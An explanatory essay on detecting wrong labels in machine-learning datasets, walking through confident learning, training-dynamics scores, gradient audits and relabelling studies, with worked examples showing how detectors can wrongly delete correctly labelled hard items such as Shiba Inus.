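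Checking a model's answers for contradictions can expose some errors without outside labels. As Gorbett and colleagues note, a model that marks both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" as true must be wrong about one of them. But the check won't catch a model that is consistently wrong, and mistakes on counterintuitive items may well be consistent.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) offers a method for finding the right answer when most voters are wrong. It asks people to answer a question and also to predict how others will answer. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people often say yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. As Scientific American's *Hive Mind* explains, those who know the right answer often expect most people to get it wrong, while the misinformed majority expects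 agreement. "No" is therefore more popular than people predicted, and the method selects it. But the method needs a minority that gives the right answer, and in a unanimous failure no model does. The only dissenting vote is the label, and a standard label doesn't record whether the person who wrote it expected others to disagree.

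## Confident learning: the method, its guarantee and its blind spot

A rule that uses only labels and model outputs can't distinguish wrong labels from mistakes the models share without assumptions about how each arises. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) stated their assumptions and proved that, when these hold, their method finds every wrong label and flags no correct one. They also released it as a free Python package, cleanlab.

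A consensus filter counts votes from several models, while confident learning usually uses the probability that one kind of model assigns to each class. The method needs only these probabilities and the recorded labels, so it works with any classifier that outputs class probabilities.

### From probabilities to a list of suspects

A model trained on a wrong label may have memorised it, so the probabilities for an item should come from a model that wasn't trained on that item. Northcutt and colleagues usually get them by four-fold cross-validation, the same rotation through four parts of the data that Brodley and Friedl used.

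MIT's lecture *Label Errors* (2024) explains the method with pictures of cows, dogs and foxes. The ten hypothetical photographs below use the same classes. Photograph 10 shows a dog labelled "fox". Photograph 7 shows a Shiba Inu, a dog breed with a fox's colouring and pointed ears, correctly labelled "dog".

| | Photograph | Label | P(cow) | P(dog) | P(fox) | Counted as |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
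| 1 | Cow | cow | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | cow |
| 2 | Cow | cow | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | cow |
| 3 | Cow in fog | cow | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | – |
| 4 | Dog | dog | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | dog |
| 5 | Dog | dog | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | dog |
| 6 | Dog | dog | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | dog |
| 7 | Shiba Inu | dog | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | fox |
| 8 | Fox | fox | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | fox |
| 9 | Fox | fox | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | fox |
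| 10 | Dog | fox | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | dog |

The method first sets each class's threshold to the average predicted probability of that class among the items with that label. For cows this is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.65 for dogs and 0.60 for foxes.

It then compares each item's three probabilities with the three thresholds. If only one class reaches its threshold, the method counts the item under that class. If several do, it picks the most probable of them, and if none does, it leaves the item out. The cow in fog drops out in this way, because its most probable class is "dog" at 0.50 and a dog needs 0.65. The results go into a table that Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint:

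| Label | Counted as cow | Counted as dog | Counted as fox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| cow | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| fox | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Some rows are too small because items were left out, so the next step scales each row up to the number of items with that label. Here the 2 in the cow row becomes 3. Dividing every count by ten then gives an estimated joint distribution, which is the share of the dataset with each combination of recorded and true label. The off-diagonal entries add up to 20%, so the method estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong, when in fact 10% are.

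The table can be useful even if nobody deletes anything. For ImageNet's training set, the table's largest off-diagonal entry was 645 images labelled "projectile" but counted as "missile". Another 417 were labelled as one "maillot" class but counted as another, because ImageNet had accidentally included two classes with that name. Entries like these suggest badly defined classes more than careless annotators.

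Northcutt and colleagues offer five rules for turning the table into a list of items to remove:

| Rule | What it flags |
|---|---|
| Plain disagreement | Every item whose most probable class differs from its label |
| Count table (the default) | Every item counted under a class other than its label |
| Prune by class | For each label, the items with the lowest probability for that label, up to the estimated number of errors |
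| Prune by noise rate | For each pair of label and suspected class, the items with the widest gap between the two probabilities, up to the estimated number for that pair |
| Both | Items that the two pruning rules agree on |

Plain disagreement flags photographs 3, 7 and 10. The other four rules spare the cow in fog and flag 7 and 10.

The two pruning rules can flag different photographs when the model gives the assigned label a low probability but does not clearly favour one alternative. Suppose an eleventh photograph shows a correctly labelled dog, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.48 for cow, 0.04 for dog and 0.48 for fox. The estimated number of wrong labels among the photographs labelled "dog" in the calibrated table is now 1.25, which rounds to one. Pruning by class flags the new photograph because it has the lowest probability for "dog". Pruning by noise rate still flags the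 Shiba Inu, because the gap between its fox and dog probabilities is 0.90, compared with 0.44 for the new photograph. The combined rule flags neither photograph.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest sorting the flagged items by the probability of the label minus that of the most probable other class. The mislabelled dog in photograph 10 scores −0.80, while the Shiba Inu, which is labelled correctly, scores −0.90 and so ranks as more suspicious.

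The last step trains a model on the remaining items and gives more weight to classes that lost some. Each remaining dog counts 1.33 times, because the method estimates that dogs make up 40% of the original data and correctly labeled dogs only 30%. This restores the balance between classes, but the extra weight goes to ordinary dogs, not Shiba Inus.

### The assumption and the theorem

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends on an item's true class and on nothing else about the item:

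P(recorded label | true class, item) = P(recorded label | true class)

In Northcutt and colleagues' example, a leopard is more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub". The assumption allows for that, but it also requires that a blurred photo of a leopard be just as likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" as a perfectly lit one.

MIT's lecture explains how this assumption helps separate labelling mistakes from the model's own. If labelling mistakes depend only on the class, any variation between two items of the same class must come from the model. The lecture does not cover mistakes that depend on the individual item, because handling them requires many assumptions about the data.

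The proof is for a model with ideal probabilities, which match how often annotators give each label to items of a given class. If annotators record 10% of dogs as foxes, the model gives every dog 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", whatever the dog looks like. The first theorem adds two conditions. Items of each class must get the correct label more often than any other label, and each label must be more common among items of its own class than among items of any other. The default rule then flags every wrong label and no correct ones, and the estimated joint distribution is correct up to rounding.

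No real model has ideal probabilities, so Northcutt and colleagues relax the requirement in two stages. The first allows a model to be systematically overconfident about a whole class. If it adds 0.1 to the fox probability of every item, the fox threshold also rises by 0.1, so the same items meet it. Plain disagreement doesn't adjust for the overconfidence, so the extra 0.1 can make "fox" the top answer for items that aren't foxes.

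The second stage allows a different error for every item and class. The error on an item may differ from the average error for that class by no more than the distance between the ideal probability and the ideal threshold. In the paper's example, someone has labelled a dog "fox". The ideal probability of "dog" is 0.9 and the threshold 0.8, so the model may underrate "dog" by up to 0.1. The ideal probability of "fox" is 0.2 and the threshold 0.6, so it may overrate "fox" by up to 0.4. Under the second theorem, the method still finds all the wrong labels and no others in a large enough dataset if all errors stay within such margins and no item reaches two thresholds at once.

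This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because only an error that moves a probability across its threshold could change the table, and the margins rule out such errors. The theorem is useful because it identifies which model errors are harmless. But an engineer can't use it to check whether a particular model makes only those errors. That would take the true labels, which the method is supposed to do without.

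Northcutt and colleagues' experiments show that models often exceed the margins. They flipped 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at a fixed rate for each pair of classes, so the assumption about labelling mistakes held. Even so, about a third of the labels the default rule flagged were correct.

### A subgroup that the model misreads

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 dogs and 1,000 foxes, and annotators swap the label on a random 10% of each. Fifty of the dogs are Shiba Inus, 45 labeled "dog" and five labeled "fox". The model gives ideal probabilities for every other animal, but it gives each Shiba Inu a probability of 0.95 for "fox" and 0.05 for "dog".

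With ideal probabilities throughout, both thresholds would be 0.82. A dog's ideal probability for "fox" is 0.10, so the theorem tolerates an overestimate of about 0.72. For the Shiba Inus the overestimate is 0.85. The method counts all fifty as foxes, with these results:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other animals, flagged | 0 | 195 |
| Other animals, kept | 1,755 | 0 |
| Shiba Inus, flagged | 45 | 0 |
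| Shiba Inus, kept | 0 | 5 |

The filter's overall precision of 81% and recall of 97.5% look good, but it gets every decision about the Shiba Inus wrong. It deletes all the correctly labeled ones and keeps all the mislabeled ones, so the only Shiba Inus left in the cleaned data are labeled "fox". If a new model were trained on that data, every Shiba Inu example would reinforce the previous model's mistake.

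The annotators in this example behaved exactly as the method assumes, and the model's errors caused the whole failure. When real annotators are confused by the same items as the model, the method misses more label errors. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes mistakes that depend on both the class and the item as the more realistic setting, and creates them by degrading the inputs, for example by blurring an image or hiding part of it. If people also tended to mistake Shiba Inus for foxes, more than five would be mislabeled, and the method would keep them all.

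Northcutt and colleagues found a real case in about ten million Amazon reviews, whose labels were the reviewers' own star ratings. Most of the 20 most suspicious labels looked wrong, such as one star for a book the reviewer had loved. But the list also included a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", for which the model predicted five stars. They noted that their classifier handled sarcasm poorly. It represented each review by the average of its word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words), which loses word order and much of the tone.

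They also used five-fold cross-validation here. Cross-validation prevents a model from repeating a label it has memorised, but all five models averaged the word vectors and so lost the same information. Random folds also give each model roughly the same mix of data. If Shiba Inus are too rare in the whole dataset for a model to learn them, they will be too rare in three quarters of it. A one-off item fares worst, because the model that scores it was, by design, trained on nothing like it.

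Averaging the probabilities of several models doesn't remove the errors they share, as it didn't with Afrin and Shihab's judges. If three models give a Shiba Inu probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 for "fox", the average is 0.90, still well above the threshold. Even when one model classifies the subgroup correctly, the others can outweigh it.

Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, tested averages of five image classifiers on several datasets. On many of these datasets, an equal average did worse than the best single model. They got more reliable results by giving more weight to models that fit the recorded labels better. But a model's fit to the whole dataset depends little on a small subgroup, so the one model that recognised Shiba Inus would gain little weight for doing so.

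### The defenders' reply

The method's developers acknowledge that it can fail. MIT's lecture lists its failure modes as really hard examples, wrong labels on 70% or more of the data, and an unsuitable model. It also says that hard examples often have no good true label. That fits a blurred photograph that could show either of two animals, but not the Shiba Inu or the sarcastic review, which a person can label easily.

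The class thresholds are the method's main advance over plain disagreement, but they correct for uneven confidence only at the level of whole classes. In the example with 2,000 animals, the Shiba Inus that the model misclassifies lower the dog threshold from 0.82 to 0.78 and hardly change the fox threshold, so the method still counts them as foxes. A threshold for each breed might help, but someone would first have to know which breeds the model misclassifies.

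Even for whole classes, the practical benefit is uncertain. Kuan and Mueller, of the company Cleanlab, ranked labels by the probability the model gave them, with and without an adjustment based on the class thresholds. On a set of food photographs, wrong labels were 4.99 times as common among the 100 most suspicious items as in the whole set, and the adjustment lowered that figure to 4.34. On a set of handwritten Roman numerals, the adjustment raised it from 5.78 to 6.24. They concluded that the adjustment doesn't reliably help, though it may suit someone who wants to treat errors in rare and common classes alike.

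Their best argument is that the output should be a ranked list for people to review. They tested their rankings on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. Wrong labels were 11.1 times as common in the top 100 as in the whole set, so practically all of the top 100 were wrong. Checking the top of the list is therefore a good use of a reviewer's limited time. A reviewer can also keep a correct label that was flagged by mistake, such as the Shiba Inu's.

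This is good advice, but the original method doesn't include a review. MIT's lecture notes, *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, give the steps as estimating the joint distribution, removing the suspect items and training on the rest. This removes every flagged item, far more than the top 100, including the less reliable flags further down the list. When Northcutt and colleagues had people check a random sample of 500 ImageNet flags, 58% showed a problem, though not always a wrong label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the method's flags on CIFAR-10 didn't match the errors people recognise, and advised caution about substituting them for human judgement.

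### How people use it now

Confident learning has become a standard method for finding label errors. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) calls it a staple of research on wrong labels, and *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) uses it as one of two detectors for testing new training objectives. Newer methods compete with it on speed. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs only one trained model and takes 14 seconds on 5,000 images, while confident learning took about 23 minutes to train four extra models.

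Li and colleagues also ran confident learning on datasets without added label errors. It flagged 0.3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and 4.6% in CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Some of those flags may have caught mistakes in the original labels. If nearly all were false alarms, automatically deleting the flagged images would remove about 2,300 correctly labeled images from CIFAR-100's training set of 50,000.

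Some researchers do delete flagged items automatically. *Usage frequency and application variety of research methods* (2026), a study of library and information science, trained a classifier to sort articles by research method. Its cleaning procedure gets predictions by cross-validation, finds the noisy items with cleanlab, and trains the final classifier on the rest, with no step for human checking.

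*Data filtering methods for training language models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) did the same with three Russian text datasets, using a small language model as the classifier. Cleanlab removed 3.75% of the largest dataset, which sorts forum messages by emotion, and the most common label among the removed messages was "sarcasm". In the second dataset, which marks sentences as linguistically acceptable or unacceptable, Cleanlab removed 18% of the sentences. More than four fifths of those were labeled "unacceptable", the rarer class. A model that misread part of a class would likely produce both patterns, but subjective labels could also produce them.

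In the smallest dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, confident learning removed 35% of the data. Shevchenko and Bruches take this as a sign of very noisy annotation, but their classifier scored only 0.64 out of 1 on this task, and a two-class model that weak will contradict roughly a third of the labels even if they are all correct. The class thresholds offer little protection here. A model that is unsure of everything has low average probabilities and therefore low thresholds, so a mild preference for the other class can be enough to flag a label. Training on the remaining data raised the score slightly, to 0.66, so some of the deleted labels were probably wrong. On the other two datasets, the score fell.

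Confident learning works less well for large language models because it needs a fixed set of classes. Such a set exists when a language model sorts messages by emotion, but not when it answers exam questions. The options A to D in a multiple-choice test don't count as classes because "B" means something different in each question, so an average probability for "B" doesn't show which answers people confuse. Open-ended questions have no list of classes at all. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) avoids this problem by asking a model whether its own answer is correct and calculating a confidence score for each answer from the probabilities of the model's reply. However, the model may be just as confident about an answer it has misjudged.

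Reinforcement learning causes a further difficulty because it concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs, as *Know When You're Wrong* notes. In the extreme case, a model gives one class a probability of 1 and the others 0. That class then reaches its threshold however high the threshold is, so confident learning flags the same items as plain disagreement would. Such a model would give the cow in fog a probability of 1 for "dog", and the method would flag it.

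Most engineers can't retrain a large language model four times for cross-validation. They can use an existing model instead if it wasn't trained on the labels. Northcutt and colleagues did this with WebVision, a collection of over a million web images, and found its suspect labels in three minutes on a laptop. But when a language model was trained on much of the public web, it's hard to be sure that its training data didn't include a public dataset and its answers. If it did, the model may reproduce a wrong answer it memorized, which would make the wrong label look correct.

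Pipelines that filter reasoning problems mostly count sampled answers instead of using the probabilities. Mistral's comparison of the majority vote with the answer key, for example, is a form of plain disagreement. It has no class thresholds, and the second theorem doesn't cover it.

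## Experiments with planted label errors: can detectors spare the hard items?

Brodley and Friedl planted label errors in their data, so they could count their filter's mistakes. Later experimenters test newer detectors the same way. They change some labels in a dataset they trust, train a model on the altered data, and count how many of the changed labels and how many of the unchanged ones the detector flags.

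Experimenters plant errors in different ways. Random errors replace a label with any class, so a bird may be labeled a truck. Pair-flip errors always change one class's label to the same other class, such as bird to dog. A third option is to use real human mistakes, as in CIFAR-10N, which contains the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from new annotators. The original labels serve as the truth. Between 9% and 40% of the new labels are wrong, depending on which annotators' answers the experimenter uses.

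A detector can score well overall on the usual count and still delete every correctly labelled item in a small, hard group, as with the Shiba Inus. To notice this, the experimenter has to know which items are hard as well as which labels are wrong.

### Scores that follow a model through training

The simplest score is the loss, which is high when a model gives the recorded label a low probability, either because the label is wrong or because the item is hard. The training objectives in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* give less weight to items whose recorded label gets a low probability, on the grounds that such labels are probably wrong, but this also reduces the weight of hard items with correct labels.

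Loss also stops working once a network has memorised its wrong labels, so several detectors record the model's output at every epoch (one pass through the training data). Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, used the margin, which is the network's raw score for the recorded class minus its highest score for any other class. They averaged it over training:

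AUM = average over epochs of (score of recorded class − highest other score)

If a photograph of a bird has the label "dog", training on that photograph raises its "dog" score, while training on other birds raises its "bird" score. The margin stays negative until the network memorises the label. For a correctly labelled dog, training on other dogs raises the "dog" score, but less so if the breed is unusual.

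A negative average margin therefore doesn't prove that a label is wrong. When 40% of CIFAR-100's labels were replaced at random, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had negative average margins. To find a better cut-off, Pleiss and colleagues moved some training items into an invented extra class, where every label is wrong by construction. They then flagged any other item whose average margin was at or below the 99th percentile for the invented class.

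*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) instead tracks the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. It calls the mean of this probability over the epochs "confidence" and the standard deviation "variability". The hypothetical photographs below are all labelled "dog", and the model trains for four epochs.

| Photograph | Probability of "dog" by epoch | Confidence | Variability | Final loss |
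|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary dog | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Unusual dog, learned late | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Fox (label wrong) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.90 |
| Shiba Inu, never learned | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.90 |

The training record helps with the unusual dog, whose probability rises, but not with the Shiba Inu, which the model treats exactly like the fox. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) describes a similar contrast in real images between hard images with correct labels, which mostly showed a mixture of agreement and disagreement during training, and mislabelled ones, which mostly showed persistent disagreement. A hard image that the model never gets right would also show persistent disagreement.

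Swayamdipta and colleagues tested confidence on WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a gap that one of two nouns should fill. They flipped 1% of the labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the flipped items from confidence alone. The classifier made no mistakes in a balanced test. On the original dataset, it flagged 31 of about 40,000 items. Two members of the team relabelled a sample without seeing the recorded labels, and judged 67% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or ambiguous. On a second dataset, the figure was 76%.

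The perfect score came from a much easier task. The team planted errors only in items that were easy for the model, to avoid flipping labels that were already wrong. A flipped label on such an item contradicts a confident, correct prediction, whereas real errors and hard items both tend to occur where the model performs poorly.

### Planting hard items as well as wrong labels

Forouzesh and Thiran closed this gap by controlling difficulty and label errors separately. They took Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and gave each class one of five levels of difficulty and one of five error rates. About 20% of all labels ended up wrong, each replaced at random. They built a separate dataset for each of their three sources of difficulty:

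- **Rarity.** Each step up in difficulty halved the number of images in a class, so the hardest classes had a sixteenth as many as the easiest.
- **Variety.** All classes had the same number of images, but the easy classes consisted mostly of rotated or flipped copies of a few photographs, while every photograph in the hardest classes was different.
- **Closeness to a boundary.** They altered the pixels to bring an image closer to the point where a strong classifier would change its answer, and kept the image only if the answer stayed the same.

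Loss, average margin and accuracy over training all changed in the same direction whether an item became harder or its label became less reliable. One other score grew with the error rate but not with difficulty. It uses an image's features, the list of numbers a network converts the image into before choosing a class. Forouzesh and Thiran averaged the features of all items with the same recorded label and measured each item's distance from that average when the network first got half the labels right. They combined this distance with accuracy over training to sort items into easy, hard and mislabelled groups, and removed the last group.

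The table compares this filter with two others. The margin filter removes the half of the data with the lowest average margins. The loss filter adds up each item's loss over training and uses a statistical model to set the cut-off.

| Source of difficulty | Filter | Wrong labels removed | Hard items kept | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rarity | Margin | 86% | 0.1% | 23.9% |
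| | Loss | 52% | 12% | 30.3% |
| | Distance and accuracy | 46% | 61% | 34.9% |
| Variety | Margin | 90% | 37% | 44.4% |
| | Loss | 63% | 69% | 45.6% |
| | Distance and accuracy | 43% | 68% | 45.4% |
| Closeness to a boundary | Margin | 99% | 51% | 47.7% |
| | Loss | 97% | 70% | 50.7% |
| | Distance and accuracy | 68% | 77% | 49.8% |

On the dataset with rare classes, the margin filter removed nearly every hard item. Removing half the data at random would have kept about half of the hard items, so the severe cut-off explains only part of the loss. Pleiss and colleagues' full method sets its cut-off with the invented class and would usually remove less, so this is not a fair test of it.

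Forouzesh and Thiran conclude that their filter is the only one that does well at both tasks on all three datasets. This is true mainly because the loss filter fails badly on the rare classes. On the other two datasets, the loss filter gave slightly higher accuracy, and on the varied classes it also removed more wrong labels while keeping as many hard items. Even on the rare classes, their filter missed more than half the wrong labels and deleted 39% of the hard items. The comparison includes no unfiltered dataset, so it doesn't show whether any filter beats keeping every item.

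They also tested their filter on datasets with real labelling mistakes, where nobody knows which items are hard. On CIFAR-10N, it led to 89.9% accuracy, against 89.4% for the next best method. On a set of animal photographs, the top two methods were nearly tied, at 83.11% and 83.06%.

The distance score works when the network's features place a hard item near the rest of its class. The wrong labels in these experiments were random, so most mislabelled images looked nothing like their recorded class, and their features were far from the class average. A correctly labelled Shiba Inu whose features resemble a fox's would also be far from the average dog. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) also looks for outliers among a network's features and catches more wrong labels than confident learning, but an item can also be an outlier because it is rare.

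### Which detector works best

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* compares detectors in 17 settings, using photographs and tabular data. Each detector flags as many items as there are wrong labels, so for every wrong label it misses, it flags a correct one. The share of errors missed therefore equals the share of flags that are false alarms. An engineer wouldn't know the number of wrong labels, but having every detector flag the same number of items makes their results comparable.

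No detector was best in every experiment. The most consistent one averages the model's probabilities over all epochs, then measures the margin between the recorded class and the most probable other class. The table compares it with the loss at the end of training.

| Dataset | Type of error | Labels wrong | Missed by averaged margin | Missed by final loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 20% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
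| CIFAR-10 | Random | 50% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pair-flip | 20% | 6.1% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10N | Human | 9% | 23.4% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10N | Human | 40% | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 20% | 9.5% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pair-flip | 20% | 17.7% | 49.3% |
| Clothing1M | Web search | 38% | 28.4% | 32.3% |
| Food-101N | Web search | 19% | 35.1% | 43.8% |

The margin's advantage is largest for pair-flip errors. Suppose a model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.3 for each of two images. For the first image, it gives one other class 0.6, and for the second, it gives no other class more than 0.1. Both images have the same loss, but only the first has a suspicious margin. This helps catch errors when annotators confuse two classes. But it also makes correctly labeled counterintuitive items look suspicious, because the model concentrates its probability on one wrong answer for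 those too.

Cross-validation, which confident learning normally relies on, often made detection worse. With pair-flip errors in CIFAR-10, a margin averaged over epochs missed 8.3% of the errors when the model had trained on the items it scored, and 18.7% when it hadn't. Each model in cross-validation trains on less data, and some may be more confident than others, which distorts the ranking when their scores are combined. Averaging over epochs already protects against memorised labels to some extent, because it includes the early epochs.

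Detectors can still work when many labels are wrong if the errors are random, because the right class then remains the most common label for each kind of image. Real errors can be harder to detect. In the part of Clothing1M used for the benchmark, one class had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most detectors did no better than random guessing on that class.

### Auditing a model that has memorised its labels

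An engineer who receives a finished model often has no record of its training, and the model may already agree with nearly all its labels, including the wrong ones. Li and colleagues designed their label-swap audit, published in November 2026, for this case. The audit uses gradients, which show how training would change each of the model's parameters to fit an item's label better.

1. For each item, compute the size of the gradient at each parameter in part of the network, and divide by the total. This leaves a pattern showing where the changes would fall, but not how large they would be.
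2. Average the patterns of all items with the same recorded label.
3. Find the other class whose average pattern is most like the item's, and compute the item's pattern again as if it had that label.
4. Flag the item if its new pattern fits the new class better than its old pattern fits the recorded one.

The gradient shrinks as the model fits a label, because it contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that label. When *p* is 0.99, the factor is only 0.01. Dividing by the total cancels this factor, so the pattern remains usable after the loss has become tiny.

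Li and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well scores separate wrong labels from right ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the noisiest labels of CIFAR-10N, the audit reached 0.94 to 0.96 after the model had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels. The loss and two scores based on gradient size reached only 0.73 to 0.76.

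Results on text were much weaker. Across nine settings with language models that sort or compare texts, the audit averaged an AUC of 0.72, and the other scores computed from a finished model averaged between 0.53 and 0.58. People cleaning a language dataset therefore can't expect the accuracy reported for photographs.

### Random errors are easier to find than human ones

Both recent studies let us compare random and human label errors on the same photographs with the same kind of model. In the benchmark, the averaged margin missed 5.7% to 7.2% of random errors in CIFAR-10. It missed 12.6% of human errors, about twice the share, even though the human error rate of 40% lies between the two random error rates.

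The difference is larger for the audit. According to Li and colleagues' figures, it caught about 94% of the errors in CIFAR-10 when a fifth of the labels were random mistakes, but only 68% when a single human annotator got about a sixth of them wrong. On CIFAR-100, it caught at least 92% of random errors and 45% of human ones.

Human errors are harder to find because people tend to confuse classes that look alike. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 groups of five, such as five kinds of tree. About 4% of random wrong labels fall in the same group as the correct label, compared with 35% of human errors. The audit caught 28% of the human errors within a group and 54% of those between groups. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 species of plants, animals and fungi. The audit caught 97% of the errors when they changed labels to a random species, but 49% when they changed them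 to a related one.

People also make more mistakes on images that are hard to recognise. In CIFAR-10H, which has labels from many annotators for each image, 62% of the wrong labels were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators chose the right class, compared with 10% of the right labels. Randomly planted errors don't follow this pattern because they fall on easy and hard images alike. The audit caught between 11% and 18% of the errors on the hard images and 39% of the other errors.

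Pair-flip errors resemble human mistakes more than random errors do, and a detector that assumes random errors can miss them. If 40% of birds have the label "dog", a network learns to give every bird a probability of roughly 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog". The mislabelled birds then have higher margins than the items in Pleiss and colleagues' invented class, and many escape detection. Their method worked well when 20% of labels were flipped this way, but its recall dropped at 30% and 40%. They thought such systematic errors were uncommon in practice.

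George and colleagues warn that testing detectors only on artificial errors can lead to wrong conclusions about them, and say that uniform random errors are easier to deal with than real ones. Their benchmark also includes labels from imperfect hand-written rules, whose errors cluster among the items the rules handle badly, much as human errors cluster on difficult images.

### Why these tests can't settle the hardest cases

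Planted errors help rank detectors and show which kinds of wrong label each one misses. The false alarm rates are less informative because they depend on which correctly labeled items the dataset contains. A model that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10's original labels classified 98.4% of new images correctly. A dataset like that contains few correctly labeled items that a good model gets wrong, so a detector can have a low false alarm rate even if it wrongly flags those items.

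One of their checks audited 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with the original labels, all treated as correct, so every flag counted as a false alarm. After two epochs of training, the model had not yet learned its hard items and misclassified 8.8% of the images, or about 440. The audit flagged 65% of those, but only 3.6% of the images the model classified correctly. After 40 epochs, false alarms had fallen from 9.0% of all images to 1.0%, because the model had fitted nearly every label.

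Most consensus filters for language models can't use this remedy. They query finished models that haven't trained on the answer key, so there are no epochs over which a hard item could gradually become easier. If every model still fails an item when the engineer filters the data, that item is like the images the CIFAR-100 model had not yet learned.

Forouzesh and Thiran don't fill the gap either. They made items hard for a particular network by giving it fewer examples, more variety or altered pixels. They kept only the altered images that a strong classifier still got right, so at least one existing model could solve them.

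A direct test would need many items that current models all fail and whose labels are certainly right, alongside similar items with planted errors. People can write questions that every model fails, as the contributors to Humanity's Last Exam did, but experts then disputed a substantial share of the answers. An experimenter would need answers that the models haven't seen and that rest on something firmer than expert opinion, such as a proof or a measurement.

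## Relabelling audits: how many flagged labels were wrong?

Someone has to check the items flagged in a real dataset to find out how many of their labels are wrong, because experiments with planted errors can't show this. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did this for ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They ran confident learning on each test set and showed each flagged item to five paid crowd workers. Each worker said whether the item matched the recorded label, the class the model preferred, both or neither. The researchers counted the recorded label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

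| Test set | Flags checked | Label judged wrong | Model's class confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 10% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 19% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 20% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 26% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 13% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 1,000 | 73% | 30% |
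| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% | 42% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 88% | 24% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% | – |

On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this rule, so deleting every flagged item would have been a mistake about half the time. Replacing each flagged label with the model's class would have been a mistake more often, since most workers chose that class alone for an average of only 19% of flagged items (last column).

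The gap between the two columns comes from items with no single agreed answer. For 552 of the 725 IMDB reviews with a "wrong" label, the workers reached no majority. In 597 of the ImageNet images, most workers saw both classes, so the recorded label was incomplete but not false. If those images count as correctly labelled, the ImageNet figure falls from 54% to 43%.

Some of the flagged labels were correct but belonged to unusual examples of their class. One photograph labelled as an airplane shows a runway from inside the cockpit, and another labelled as a sewing machine shows only a small part of an old one. A model trained without hard examples like these would learn less about what airplanes and sewing machines can look like.

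The workers could see the class the model predicted, along with typical examples of it, which may have swayed them. Northcutt and colleagues found that some corrections were wrong even when all five workers agreed on them.

### Stricter agreement catches fewer of the errors

Checking only the flagged items doesn't show how many wrong labels a filter missed. Guo could also count the missed errors because two other projects, ReImageNet and ReaL, had relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set. ReImageNet's annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, while ReaL's annotators accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed.

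Guo tested 103 classifiers, but the main result concerns the 66 trained on ImageNet's own labels. Among the images that all 66 miss, the share of wrong labels is 61% according to ReImageNet and 69% according to ReaL, compared with 11.1% and 15.7% overall. The two projects disagree on whether the label is right for 14% of the images, so neither can serve as an exact standard.

Three quantities determine the share of wrong labels among the flagged images:

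share wrong among flagged = (share wrong overall × share of wrong labels that get flagged) / share of images flagged

Bayes' rule also gives the filter's recall. ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision on 48,912 images and found 5,410 wrong labels. All 66 classifiers disagreed with the label on 1,833 of these images, or 3.75%. Recall is therefore 0.61 × 0.0375 / 0.111, or about 21%. The filter caught roughly 1,120 wrong labels and missed about 4,290, so 9% of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

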